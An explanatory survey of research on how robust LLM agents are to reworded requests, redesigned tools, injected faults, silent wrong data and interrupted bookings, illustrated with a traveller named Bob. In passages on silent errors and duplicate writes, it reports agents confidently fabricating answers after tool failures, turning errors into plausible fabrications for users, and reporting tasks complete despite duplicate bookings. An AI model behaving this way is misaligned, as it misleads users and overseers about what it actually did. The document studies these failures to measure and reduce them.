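Princeton University's summary calls sensitivity to paraphrasing a key differentiator between models. Most of the evidence comes from GAIA, where several models lost a good deal of accuracy, while most leading models lost very little on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because any sensible reading of a request to a booking system leads to the same few tool calls, whereas a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can start an entirely different web search. A τ-bench agent can also ask the customer what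 they meant, which may help.

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, also found small effects. They tested 21 models, mostly small and mid-sized, on 199 requests. Typos, paraphrased requests and paraphrased tool descriptions together lowered each model's score by less than five points on average. The margin of error for each model was about seven points, so no single model's drop is distinguishable from zero, though every model's score fell.

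This benchmark grades the agent's tool call, not the records it leaves. The difference may matter for an earlier result that Zhou and colleagues cite. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor found drops of 13% to 19% on the Berkeley leaderboard after rephrasing requests and modifying the set of tools, and many of the errors were mismatched values in the calls. If an agent passes "Paris" where the answer key has "PAR" and the airline accepts both, the call is marked wrong even though the booking is right. A check of the end state would count only the mismatches that changed the outcome.

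### Renaming tools and redesigning them

In their interface test on τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues changed the format of the data the agent reads. A departure time of "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM", the status "confirmed" became "CONFIRMED", and the field "reservation_id" became "reservationId". The harness translated the agent's calls back into the old format, so the database stayed the same. Most models scored close to 1. On GAIA the test also altered the question, for instance by removing capitals and adding "please", so the GAIA score partly reflects wording.

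Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that agents also face other changes in practice. Liu and colleagues tested many more, using 32 versions of the same set of tools and 2,748 requests. They counted a run as successful if it carried out exactly the required actions, whichever version the agent was using. The table shows some results for Qwen3-4B, a small model, with examples of how each change might look in Bob's travel system.

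| Change to the tools | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | search, hold, confirm, show itinerary | 77% |
| Descriptions removed | the same tools with no explanations | 78% |
| Group name added | "travel_confirm" for "confirm" | 70% |
| Tools split by option | one search tool for each cabin class | 76% |
| All tools merged | one "travel" tool with an "action" setting | 36% |
| Transaction | open a booking, enter each detail separately, then commit | 28% |
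| Discovery | ask for the tool's settings before using it | 7% |

Across the nine open models, merging all of a domain's tools into one lowered scores by a median of 19 points, while splitting them reduced scores only slightly. Changing the appearance of individual tools barely lowered most models' scores. The pattern held on τ²-bench's retail tasks, where merging lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score by 30 points.

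Newer models coped better, but unevenly. Switching between equivalent sets of tools changed the success rates of GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash by 32 points each. Both had particular trouble with large catalogues of tools shown all at once, including one that only added a prefix to each name. The length of the list may have mattered more than the names.

The transaction and discovery versions lead to the same end states but require more calls, so the task is not strictly unchanged. An agent that gets each call right 95% of the time would succeed 95% of the time with one call and 81% with four. Some of the loss therefore comes from the extra calls, and only the rest from the unfamiliar design.

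The harness's rules also affect results. Some models, faced with a merged tool, chose the right action but called it by its old name, and the harness rejected the call. Liu and colleagues reran the tests with a harness that accepted such calls and found the largest recovery on the fully merged tools. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) also describes a harness that rejects old names, in a test that first renames the tools and then merges several into one. A company that replaces its booking tools could reduce these failures by accepting the old names for a while.

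Zhou and colleagues added misleading alternatives to the list of tools. Duplicates of the correct tool typically lowered scores by 10 to 20 points, and misleading names or descriptions by about 40. Models often chose a tool whose name suggested that it was cheap or fast even when its description listed a higher cost. Some of these tests do not clearly preserve the task, because they put the misleading description on the correct tool. The comparison is also uneven, because the baseline includes a group of requests that the tests with added tools leave out. Judging by the published counts, that group is about a third of the total.

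Training can fix specific weaknesses. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on a mixture of seven tool designs, its success rate rose by 43 points on merged tools and 68 on discovery. The gains extended to new combinations of familiar changes but not to new kinds of change, so a high score on one set of redesigned tools is weak evidence of how a model will handle the next redesign. A company can instead test its own redesign on a small sample, since running a model on about a hundred of the system's real requests ranked the designs by difficulty nearly as well as the full set of requests did.

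### Problems with the ratio

The score that Rabanser and colleagues use makes strong and weak agents comparable, but it can mislead when the baseline is low. An agent that passes one of the 26 airline tasks, and still passes one after rewording, gets a perfect 1. An agent that drops from two tasks to one gets 0.5, the same as an agent that drops from 24 to 12. If the baseline is zero, the ratio is undefined.

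Subtracting the two accuracies has the opposite fault, because a weak agent's accuracy has less room to fall. Two models that Zhou and colleagues tested with misleading names and descriptions show this.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoopTool-32B | 77.9% | 27.0% | 50.9 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 51.8% | 14.6% | 37.2 | 0.28 |

LoopTool-32B looks less robust when measured by points lost but more robust when measured by the ratio. A company choosing between the models would care most about accuracy after the change, and LoopTool-32B is clearly ahead on that measure.

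Neither measure shows whether the agent passes different tasks after rewording if the total stays the same. If an agent passes 13 of 26 tasks before rewording and the other 13 afterwards, its ratio is 1 and its loss is zero, although the result changed for every customer. Counting the tasks that switch from pass to fail and from fail to pass would reveal this. The tester would then need to subtract the number that switch when the wording stays the same.

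Capping the ratio at 1 biases its average downward. Suppose a rewording has no effect, and chance alone spreads the ratio around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average would be 1 without the cap but about 0.96 with it, because the cap lowers every ratio above 1 to 1 while leaving the rest unchanged.

The cap can also hide flaws in the test itself. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), one partly trained model reached 79% accuracy on blurred instructions, about a fifth higher than on the original ones. Its capped score would be 1, the same as if accuracy had not changed. After a gain that large, the tester should recheck the reworded requests, since the rewording may have given away part of the answer, as the Eiffel Tower paraphrase did.

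## Experiments in which tools return errors or wrong data

An agent that copes with any wording of a customer's request can still fail if the airline's booking service doesn't respond. To measure fault tolerance, testers make tools fail on purpose and check whether the agent still leaves the right records. Engineers call this fault injection and have long used it on hardware, operating systems and the connections between programs. These tests interfere only with the messages between an agent and its tools, whereas chaos engineering disrupts a whole live service.

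### How an injector works

The injector is a wrapper, a small program that sits between the agent and its tools. It handles each tool call in five steps:

1. It intercepts the call and reads the tool's name and the details the agent supplied.
2. It draws a random number and consults a fault profile, a list of faults and their probabilities, to decide whether this call should go wrong and how.
3. If the call should succeed, it passes the call to the tool and returns the reply unchanged.
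4. If the call should go wrong, it returns an error message, holds up the reply, or runs the tool and alters the result before the agent sees it.
5. It logs any fault it injected.

The injector in Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* returns a timeout without running the tool, so the agent can safely try again. A real timeout may arrive after an airline has made the booking, so a retry could book the flight twice.

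The random numbers usually come from a seeded generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Two agents tested with the same seed can still encounter different faults if they make different calls. If the third call is set to fail, an agent that searches, places a hold and then confirms will have its confirmation fail, while an agent that searches twice before placing the hold will have the hold fail.

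The wrapper that injects faults could itself disturb the agent, for example by slowing every reply. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) therefore ran every task without the wrapper, with a wrapper that changed nothing, and with a wrapper that injected faults. Scores were similar in the first two conditions and much lower in the third, so the drop must come from the faults rather than the wrapper.

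### What a 17.5% fault rate does to a task

In Gupta's medium profile, 17.5% of tool calls go wrong, split among five kinds of fault. The table includes an example of each from Bob's booking.

| Fault | Example | Share of faults | Chance on any one call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | the confirmation gets no answer | 25% | 4.4% |
| Rate limit | "too many requests, try again later" | 25% | 4.4% |
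| Partial reply | the flight list stops after BA-200 | 20% | 3.5% |
| Schema drift | "price" arrives under another name | 15% | 2.6% |
| Stale data | the search shows last week's prices | 15% | 2.6% |

Half of these faults show the agent that something is wrong, while the other half return data that may look normal. For example, if a shortened list omits AA-500, the agent may book BA-200 without knowing that anything is missing.

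Gupta labels this profile λ = 0.2, but the actual fault rate is 17.5%, and the mix of faults changes from one level to the next. The fault intensity λ, like the perturbation level ε, is therefore best read as a label for a test configuration.

The rate applies to calls, but the tester scores whole tasks. If each call goes wrong independently with probability p, a task of n calls meets at least one fault with probability

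1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose also that an agent recovers from 80% of the faults it meets, makes no other mistakes, and fails the task whenever it doesn't recover. Its success rate is then (1 − 0.2p)^n. The table applies both formulas to the average number of calls in each of Gupta's four lines of business, and to the 10.4 calls per run that Claude Opus 5 averaged on ThinkingBox's longer tasks.

| Tasks | Calls per task | Chance of at least one fault | Success rate of the same agent |
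|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 2.1 | 33% | 93% |
| Online shop | 4.6 | 59% | 85% |
| Customer support | 4.8 | 60% | 84% |
| Travel | 5.4 | 65% | 82% |
| ThinkingBox | 10.4 | 86% | 69% |

The agent is equally good at recovering in every row, but it looks much less fault-tolerant on long tasks. These figures are approximate because they use average task lengths and leave out the calls that retries would add, which can also go wrong. Still, they show why the same agent can score very differently on two benchmarks with the same λ.

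Testers can avoid this by counting recoveries per fault. Gupta's simpler agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults, or 81%. Gupta counted only explicit errors as faults in a related test, and seems to have done so here. If the figure covers one model's 120 runs with faults, the fault profile should have produced about 89 faults, including 44 timeouts or rate limits, which is close to the 47 counted. The 81% therefore probably doesn't measure how the agent handled incomplete or outdated data.

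### Faults that pass and faults that stay

How long a fault lasts matters as much as how often it occurs. Iannillo and colleagues distinguish three patterns. A transient fault clears up by itself, like a timeout during a brief surge of traffic. A permanent fault affects every call until somebody fixes the cause, like an expired password for the booking system. An intermittent fault recurs in bursts, like a server that fails whenever it is overloaded.

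An agent should retry after a transient fault, but after a permanent one it needs to find another route or tell the user that it can't complete the task. Agents make mistakes in both cases, giving up after transient faults and retrying after permanent ones. *ComplexMCP* (2026) describes models that abandon a task after a transient error, and Gupta saw agents give up after a rate limit. In the reasoning that Iannillo and colleagues examined, no agent worked out whether a fault was permanent. Agents tended to blame the format of their request, change a detail and call the tool again. In one run, an agent retried the same failing tool 12 times in a row.

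Gupta draws faults independently, so a call that has just failed has an 82.5% chance of succeeding when retried. Most of the explicit errors are therefore transient, and simply retrying handles them well.

### Permanent faults and a 60% drop

Iannillo and colleagues based their mix of faults on problems people had reported. Their injector, MCP-Injector, works on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public MCP projects and had GPT-4o classify each reported failure by type and duration. Two researchers independently checked 117 threads and agreed closely with each other.

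In the resulting profile, 91.3% of faults are permanent, 8.0% intermittent and under 1% transient. Explicit errors make up 71%, wrong or malformed replies 19%, and delays or missing replies 10%. Iannillo and colleagues warn that public reports overrepresent lasting problems, which seems right because few people report a timeout that went away. They therefore treat the profile as a stress test, since it reflects which faults people report rather than how often tools fail.

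The experiment used two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, which have about 20 and 120 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model ran in three agent stacks (the software that turns a model into an agent). Each combination of model and stack ran 25 tasks with three seeds under three wrapper conditions, for a total of 1,350 runs. Most tasks asked for information, such as a comparison or a calculation, and GPT-4o mini scored the answers from 0 to 10.

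The mean score fell 60%, from 8.08 with the inactive wrapper to 3.23 with faults. Most agents still finished, so the drop came mainly from poor answers. Among runs that finished both with and without faults, the score fell 57%.

| | gpt-oss-20B | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Finished without faults | 99.1% | 96.9% |
| Finished with faults | 95.6% | 91.1% |
| Mean score of finished runs, with faults | 3.26 | 3.68 |
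| Mean score with faults, counting unfinished runs as zero | 3.12 | 3.35 |

Iannillo and colleagues conclude that a larger model doesn't bring more fault tolerance, but their data can't rule out a large benefit. The larger model finished fewer runs but gave slightly better answers, and with faults it kept about the same share of its normal score as the smaller model. The estimated difference in that share was −0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to 0.37. The overall score with faults was about 40% of the normal one, so a difference of 0.37 would have nearly doubled the share a model kept. Both models are small by current standards and come from one family.

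The stack that plans a new list of tool calls in every round switched to a different tool after 68% of faults. The other two stopped calling tools after 44% and 49% of faults. LangChain, one of these two, kept the largest share of its normal score, but its advantage over the others was barely distinguishable from chance. It also made far fewer calls than the replanning stack, so the advantage may not come from its error handling.

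### Why the score couldn't recover

Much of the drop is due to how long the faults last. MCP-Injector draws a fault at the first tool call, and if the fault is permanent, it affects every later call to every tool. In more than four-fifths of the runs with faults switched on, the agent never received a fault-free reply from any tool, so switching tools, which is often the best response to a permanent fault, couldn't help.

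After an agent encountered one fault, further faults barely affected its score. Runs with at least one fault averaged 2.72, while runs without faults averaged 6.93. This comparison is confounded because in more than half of the runs without faults, the agent called no tools at all.

When every tool was broken, the score depended largely on what the model could answer from memory. Scores fell by only 19% on unit conversions but by 97% on a task about current trends in games. The scoring also penalized honesty, giving zero on every measure to an agent that explained that it couldn't search for nearby places and offered to try another approach. Another agent did its unit conversions from memory without calling a tool and got 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task.

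A state check would treat these cases differently, because an agent can't create Bob's reservation from memory. But if the booking system is down throughout the run, every agent fails a check for that reservation, including one that tells Bob the truth. A better test would either leave a second way to book or change the correct end state to an unchanged reservations table plus a support ticket describing the problem. Requiring the ticket ensures that an agent that does nothing still fails.

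### Why other models stayed near the ceiling

Rabanser and colleagues injected faults into 20% of calls, more than Gupta did, yet most of their 15 models kept nearly all of their normal accuracy. They describe this as models handling genuine technical failures gracefully, but their published outline of the injector suggests a simpler explanation, that the wrapper repaired most of the faults before the agent saw them.

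When the wrapper injects a fault, it makes up to three recovery attempts of its own. These succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, and the agent sees an error only if all three fail. The share of calls that return a fault to the agent is therefore

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

or about 2.1%. On a task of 5.4 calls, only 11% of runs would include a visible fault, compared with 65% under Gupta's profile. An agent that gave up at every fault it saw would still keep about 89% of its normal success rate on such tasks. The test could hardly have separated models that recover well from models that don't.

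| | Gupta's medium profile | Rabanser and colleagues | Iannillo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that return a fault to the agent | 17.5% | about 2.1% | all of them, in most runs |
| Chance that repeating a failed call works | 82.5% | about 98% | almost none, in most runs |
| Faults that alter or remove data instead of giving an error | 50% | 10% | 19% |
| Grading | state check | state check or exact answer | language model, from 0 to 10 |
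| Models | Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 15 commercial models | two small open models |

The near-perfect scores and the 60% drop are compatible because Rabanser and colleagues tested strong models with rare, brief errors, while Iannillo and colleagues tested weaker models with a total breakdown. The duration of the faults is probably the main reason for the gap, but the models, tasks and grading also differed, so the comparison can't prove it. Iannillo and colleagues' own data can't settle it either, since only 9 of their 1,905 injected faults were transient or intermittent.

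A test of how a failure's duration affects agents would vary the duration and hold everything else constant. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) reports that the ToolMaze benchmark combines explicit and silent failures with transient and permanent ones, which is the right kind of design for this test.

### Tool errors that nobody injected

Agents also encounter many tool errors when testers don't introduce any. In ThinkingBox, Li and colleagues counted an average of 1.68 tool errors per run for Claude Opus 5, 2.10 for GPT-6 Astra and 2.91 for Kimi-K2.6. Between 16% and 25% of the agents' calls returned errors, about the same rate as in Gupta's medium profile.

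These errors often mean that the agent asked for something the tool couldn't do. For example, the bank's agent couldn't have granted write access by repeating its failed request, because it first had to revoke the employee's old access.

Li and colleagues gave every failed run one of four labels. The table shows each label's average share across 14 models.

| Label | What it covers | Share of failures |
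|---|---|---|
| Tool usage | an error, unmet condition or failed lookup from which the agent didn't recover | 79.9% |
| No state-changing action | the agent never made a required change | 2.9% |
| Incomplete user resolution | the agent ended with an unfinished or contradictory reply | 7.0% |
| Wrong state update | the agent made a change that left the wrong records | 10.3% |

The order of the labels inflates the first figure, because a program tests them from top to bottom and assigns the first that fits. If an agent fails to find a customer's old ticket and later refunds the wrong order, the run counts as a tool problem even if the ticket had nothing to do with the refund. Li and colleagues accept that the labels describe what is visible in a run and don't identify a unique cause.

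Tool errors are common enough to matter, but the labels cover only failed runs, so they don't show how many successful runs also contained an unresolved error. In the earlier comparison of simple checks, which used a slightly different group of models, about two-thirds of failed runs ended with no explicit error in the last tool reply. An agent may have encountered an error early, moved on, and failed for another reason.

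The share of failures labelled as tool problems was 97.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 96.4% for Claude Opus 5, but 62.5% for the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B. Perhaps strong models rarely fail in other ways, or they attempt more and so encounter more errors. Testers could find out by removing the cause of each error, rerunning the task, and counting how many failures become successes.

### Wrong data without an error

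Silent tool errors are the hardest faults to handle. *RITE* (2026), which tests shopping agents, calls a tool error silent when the reply has the expected format and raises no error but contains wrong content, such as the wrong category of product, a changed number or an outdated value.

Real services also return errors or wrong data that no tester introduced. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) sent four versions of a query to a commercial search service that can filter by seniority and company size. The service reported success every time.

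| Seniority | Company size | Results |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | left out | 160,884 |

The service expects a comma in the size range. When the query contained a hyphen, the service ignored the filter and returned the same number of results as it did with no size limit. When the query spelled out "vice_president", the service returned nothing, and an agent could easily conclude that no such people exist. An agent could catch the ignored filter by repeating the query without it and comparing the counts, which is a form of metamorphic testing.

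*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) measured how often agents notice that a tool has returned an error or wrong data. Agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, and the rate was almost the same for timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters. They treated a plausible wrong value as a problem in 58.8% of trials. However, they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked.

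False alarms inflate the 58.8% detection rate. If agents raise them at the same 26.8% rate when the value is wrong, they detect only about 44% of wrong values, because (0.588 − 0.268) / (1 − 0.268) ≈ 0.44. An agent that notices a problem also still has to handle it.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 multi-step tasks on a real file system, databases and a local web server. They injected nine types of fault and followed the agents through to their final answers. Across 2,100 runs with faults, the agents recovered and gave the right answer in 19% to 68% of runs, and confidently gave a wrong answer in 6% to 26%.

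How often agents fabricated answers depended more on the type of fault than on the model. When a tool denied access, agents tended to admit failure. When it returned part of the data, they fabricated an answer in up to 38% of runs. Partial data can therefore do more harm than no data, because it gives the agent enough material to continue. Fabrication also rose by 8.3 percentage points when Kaynar and colleagues stopped the agents from reasoning in writing before they acted.

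*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant in daily use whose model sometimes rewrote errors as fluent, plausible fabrications for the user. The system had more than 4,000 automated tests, but people reading its output caught about 70% of the silent failures.

An end-state check fairly tests how an agent handles a silent fault only if the agent can discover the correct data. For example, a flight search might return last week's prices, but the reply to a hold request might show today's. If nothing reveals the current prices, an agent that picks the cheapest listed flight has done its job but will fail the check because of the tool's error.

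### Warnings, and withholding the data

If agents can't reliably spot bad data, the harness can check it for them. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that compares an agent's claims with the tools' output and tells the agent what to correct. It raised the share of correct recoveries from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrications from 17.3% to 10.8%. Even with the monitor, more than four runs in ten didn't end in a correct answer.

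A warning may not prevent a wrong answer even when the agent understands it. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents on failures like those found in 15 real services. Agents often mentioned the warning and became less confident, but still gave a wrong answer 70.1% of the time. A short instruction that allowed them to answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%, with a range of 0% to 59% across models. The instruction had no effect without a warning, so it seems to work by giving agents an acceptable way to act on their doubts.

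Withholding the suspect value reduced wrong answers to 1.7% because the agent had no number to repeat, but it also left the customer without an answer. For Bob, a harness that blocked last week's prices would prevent a bad booking, but he would still need current prices to make a good one. The harness would also block good data whenever its check was mistaken, so in the same study, checks that a program learned from data only trigger warnings.

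### Matching the repair to the fault

To recover from an error, the harness or the agent must choose a suitable response. *Same Error, Different Recovery* lists several ways common agent frameworks already handle some errors. For example, Google's Agent Development Kit has an add-on that retries a failed tool up to three times with advice to the model, while OpenAI's Agents SDK turns the error into a message the model can read. The same model may therefore appear more or less fault-tolerant depending on the framework, even with the same fault profile.

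Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, propose a more selective orchestrator, the part of the harness that decides what happens next. It monitors each step for signs of failure, infers the type of failure, chooses a repair, checks the result and records what it did. It retries after a timeout, corrects a badly formed request, and fetches new data when the old data is stale. It can also switch tools, make a new plan, or hand the task to a person. Limits on attempts, time, cost and depth keep it from trying forever.

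They compared this system with simpler ones on 100 tasks, using the same schedule of faults for each.

| Method | Success rate in the main test | Success rate with one recovery attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Self-healing | 98.8% | 94.0% |
| Retry only | 94.5% | 85.3% |
| Start again with a new plan | 93.8% | 88.2% |

The advantage is largest when the system gets only one attempt, as expected if it picks the right repair more often. With more attempts, the simpler methods can find a working repair by chance.

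The results support matching repairs to faults, but they probably overstate what a company would gain. The main test used fixed, predictable tools to isolate the orchestrator, and a live language model chose and made the tool calls only in a smaller follow-up. The system also recovers only from failure types its designers defined in advance. A real service can fail in ways that fit none of these types, or in ways that look like one type but need the repair for another.

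In a separate test with plausible but wrong results, the self-healing system accepted none of them because a verifier checked each result first. Such checks are easier in a benchmark, where the designers know which results are wrong. A verifier for Bob's booking would need a second source for current fares, and it would confirm the wrong price if that source used the same outdated records.

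## Experiments in which an action is interrupted

If a flight search times out, the agent can search again, because searching doesn't change the airline's records. A write that times out, such as a booking, is harder to handle, because the timeout shows only that no reply came. The airline may never have received the request, may have made the booking and lost the reply, or may still be processing the request. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) distinguishes the response channel, which carries the reply to the agent, from the effect channel, through which the action changes the records.

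Suppose the airline's tool books a flight in one call, and Bob's call times out. The table shows how many reservations he ends up with and is adapted from a scoring scheme in *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026).

| What the agent does next | Request never arrived | Booking made, reply lost | Booking still in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the request again | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Sends it again with its original idempotency key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
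| Gives up | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent receives the same timeout in all three columns. If the task also includes a hotel, an agent that gives up may leave Bob with a room in Paris and no flight.

### Making a retry safe

An operation f is idempotent if doing it twice leaves the same records as doing it once, so f(f(s)) = f(s) for every state s. Setting a reservation's status to "confirmed" is idempotent, while adding a reservation isn't.

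An idempotency key makes it safe to repeat an operation that would otherwise take effect twice, such as booking a flight. The agent or harness attaches a unique label to the request, and the airline stores the label with the result. If the same label arrives again, the airline returns the stored result instead of making another booking. Adding a key only to the retry doesn't help, because the airline has no earlier request stored under that key. Services may also delete old keys, after which a retry could create a duplicate booking.

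Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its details and a time window. A retry in the next window would get a new key, and two deliberate, identical bookings in the same window would become one. Giving each intended action its own identifier avoids both problems, provided the harness stores it.

Another method is to read back, or check whether the booking exists before retrying. Mansoor and colleagues' check returns true, false or unknown, and their harness retries only on false. But a booking still in progress looks the same as one that never started.

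A compensating action undoes an earlier one, as a refund undoes a payment. Compensating actions have the same difficulty, because refunding a payment that never went through gives money away.

### Bob's second booking

Suppose the airline books AA-500 for Bob as R-1041, the reply is lost, and the agent retries. If the retry includes the original idempotency key, the airline returns R-1041 again. Without a key, the airline creates a second booking, R-1042, and Bob pays 600 instead of 300, although the agent receives a success message in both cases.

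The table shows which checks detect the problem, assuming the airline deletes cancelled reservations. The last column uses an effect ledger, which lists every change the service made, including those it later reversed.

| What the agent does | Closing message | Reservations made | Reservations left | Two predicates | Golden state or change list | Effect ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retries with the original key | "Bob is booked on AA-500." | 1 | 1 | pass | pass | pass |
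| Retries without a key | "Bob is booked on AA-500." | 2 | 2 | **pass** | fail | fail |
| Retries without a key, then cancels the extra | "Bob is booked on AA-500." | 2 | 1 | **pass** | **pass** | fail |
| Gives up | "I couldn't book the flight." | 1 | 1 | pass | pass | pass |

The verdicts in bold miss a duplicate. Only the ledger shows the booking that the agent later cancelled, which matters if the airline charged a cancellation fee. In the last row, the records are right but the message is wrong, so Bob may buy a second ticket himself.

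### How often agents repeat a write

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Jiapeng Li (2026) graded 25,930 runs by nine models against such a ledger, using six simulated services. When the service made the change but lost the reply, the six strongest models duplicated the change in 0.5% of runs, because they usually read back the service's state before retrying. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%.

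The strong models did much worse when reading back couldn't help. They duplicated 56% of writes that were still in progress and 74% of writes that the network had delivered twice. Double delivery produces no error, so the agent has no reason to check.

Li proves that better checking can't solve the first problem. The proof compares a case in which the request never runs with one in which it runs after a delay δ. Until the request runs, every read returns the same result in both cases. An agent that finishes the task in the first case must retry within some time T. If δ is longer than T plus any lag in the readings, the agent will also retry in the second case and create a duplicate.

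Waiting before checking works if the longest possible delay is short and known. When every delay was 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes got 99% of runs exactly right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour got only 84% exactly right.

Keys worked better. When Li let every write accept a key, agents attached keys in 98% of runs with faults, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried.

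In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. These results may also overstate the agents' reliability, because every instruction asked for each action to happen exactly once. Without that request, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that the agent could resolve by reading back the state.

Agents can also retry with the wrong key. Liu, Liu and Lu gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an invalid one. It retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid one an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "candidate recovery key". In 11 of those 40 it used the invalid key. If the first request failed, a retry with the invalid key still leaves the right records, so an agent that chose the wrong key can pass a state check by luck.

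### Interrupting an action at chosen points

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested the runtime, the part of the harness that carries out tool calls. The full version handles an action in five steps:

1. It checks that the action is authorised.
2. It notes in a ledger of its own that the action is about to start.
3. It sends the request, with an idempotency key, to the system that will make the change.
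4. It saves a sealed record of what happened.
5. It marks the action as complete in the ledger.

After a crash, the agent checks for the saved record. If there isn't one, it queries the other system to find out whether the change took place, a step called reconciliation.

Xu injected ten kinds of fault. Three occur before the change: invalid authorisation, a crash after the ledger entry, and a crash just before the change. Four occur after it: a lost or delayed reply, a crash before the ledger is complete, an error in saving the record, and an error in completing the ledger. The other three are a pause or forced stop, a repeated request, and tampering with the saved records.

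Two models, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, supplied 96 responses to 24 constructed cases before the tests began. Xu replayed these responses, so no model reacted to a fault. The tools added an alert, created or updated a ticket, or changed a case's status, the last only if the status was still the expected one. There were 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux.

To grade the results, Xu compared the runtime's ledger with a record kept by the system that made the changes. A change is "orphaned" if it happened but has no final entry in the ledger. Recovery means that a restart reaches the correct final status without human help. The main counts were the same on both platforms, but the last figure in the table comes from a follow-up on Linux.

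| Version of the runtime | Repeated changes | Orphaned changes | Outcome unknown after a crash | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three simpler versions | 117 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 34 of 100 | no recovery step |
| Full version | 0 of 200 | 0 of 170 | 0 of 100 | 300 of 300 |
| Without the ledger steps | 0 of 300 | 170 of 170 | 0 of 100 | 200 of 300 |
| Without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

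Xu also looked for omissions, cases in which the runtime reported a change that never happened. Neither the full version nor the one without the ledger steps produced any in 200 trials. This measure is narrow because it excludes actions that the runtime left unfinished but didn't report as done.

Idempotency alone wasn't enough. The version without reconciliation never repeated a change, but after every crash it couldn't determine whether the change had happened. Bob, for example, would have at most one reservation, but nobody could tell him whether he had one.

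This seems to conflict with another of Jiapeng Li's proofs, which shows that resending a request with the same key until a reply arrives is enough, provided that the service returns the original result. But Xu's runtime doesn't resend an unfinished action; it reports the action as ambiguous. The key prevents a duplicate, but finishing the action after a crash also requires a stored copy of the key that survived the crash and a way to get an answer.

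Some of the results in the table follow directly from the design, because a runtime with no step for completing the ledger is bound to leave orphaned changes. Xu also removed four related features at once, so the test can't show which of them mattered.

The duplicate rates depend on the mix of tools. In the follow-up with lost and delayed replies, each simpler version repeated the change in 66 of 100 trials. It repeated every alert and every ticket update but no status change, because the case no longer had the expected status by the time of the retry. The duplicate rate would have been 100% in a test with only alerts and 0% in one with only status changes. Repeating a ticket update may not change the ticket any further, so a comparison of end states might detect only the 32 repeated alerts.

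*UndoBench* (2026) also shows that the effect of a retry depends on the tools. Simple retries after a lost reply caused duplicates in 60% of trials on one payment task and 35% on another. On a database task they caused none, because the database refused a second copy. In five workflows with neither keys nor a rule against duplicates, all 400 retries created duplicates.

Xu's full version also blocked all 100 unauthorised actions, but so did a much simpler one. The full version ran at about one-seventh the speed of the simplest version. When it couldn't save its records, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved, even if the change had been made. The close match between the Windows and Linux results adds little evidence, since both ran the same software on the same 24 cases.

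### Recovery in a real application

*AgentFaultBench* (Sachin Gupta, 2026) tested live models on an isolated copy of GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. Sachin Gupta is not the Gupta who wrote *ReliabilityBench*. The agent must read files, look through the existing issues (reports of problems), create one new issue, write a report, leave everything else unchanged and verify the result. The prompt supplies the exact text, so the tasks test execution, not writing. They cover three kinds of incident: publishing private information, overwriting evidence and contaminating a report.

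The harness injects faults between the agent and GitLab, so the agent's changes in GitLab are real even when the error messages it receives are simulated. A run reaches state completion if the issue and report are correct and nothing else has changed. Full success also requires the specified reads, a genuine verification and a valid final message.

One experiment directly interrupted write operations. The table combines the full successes of GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1, and excludes runs with unknown outcomes. The safeguards include limits on permissions and retries, and a check that the work is complete.

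| Fault | No safeguards | Safeguards | Safeguards and recovery help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request never sent | 65 of 72 | 37 of 72 | 39 of 72 |
| Change made, reply lost | 60 of 72 | 61 of 72 | 63 of 72 |
| Change made, reply lost, next read out of date | 13 of 71 | 49 of 72 | 47 of 70 |

Safeguards helped greatly when an outdated read made a finished change look missing, but did harm when the request had never been sent. This is probably because rules against repeating an uncertain write prevent duplicates but also stop necessary retries. The agents with safeguards also had a stricter time limit, so the rules may not explain the whole difference.

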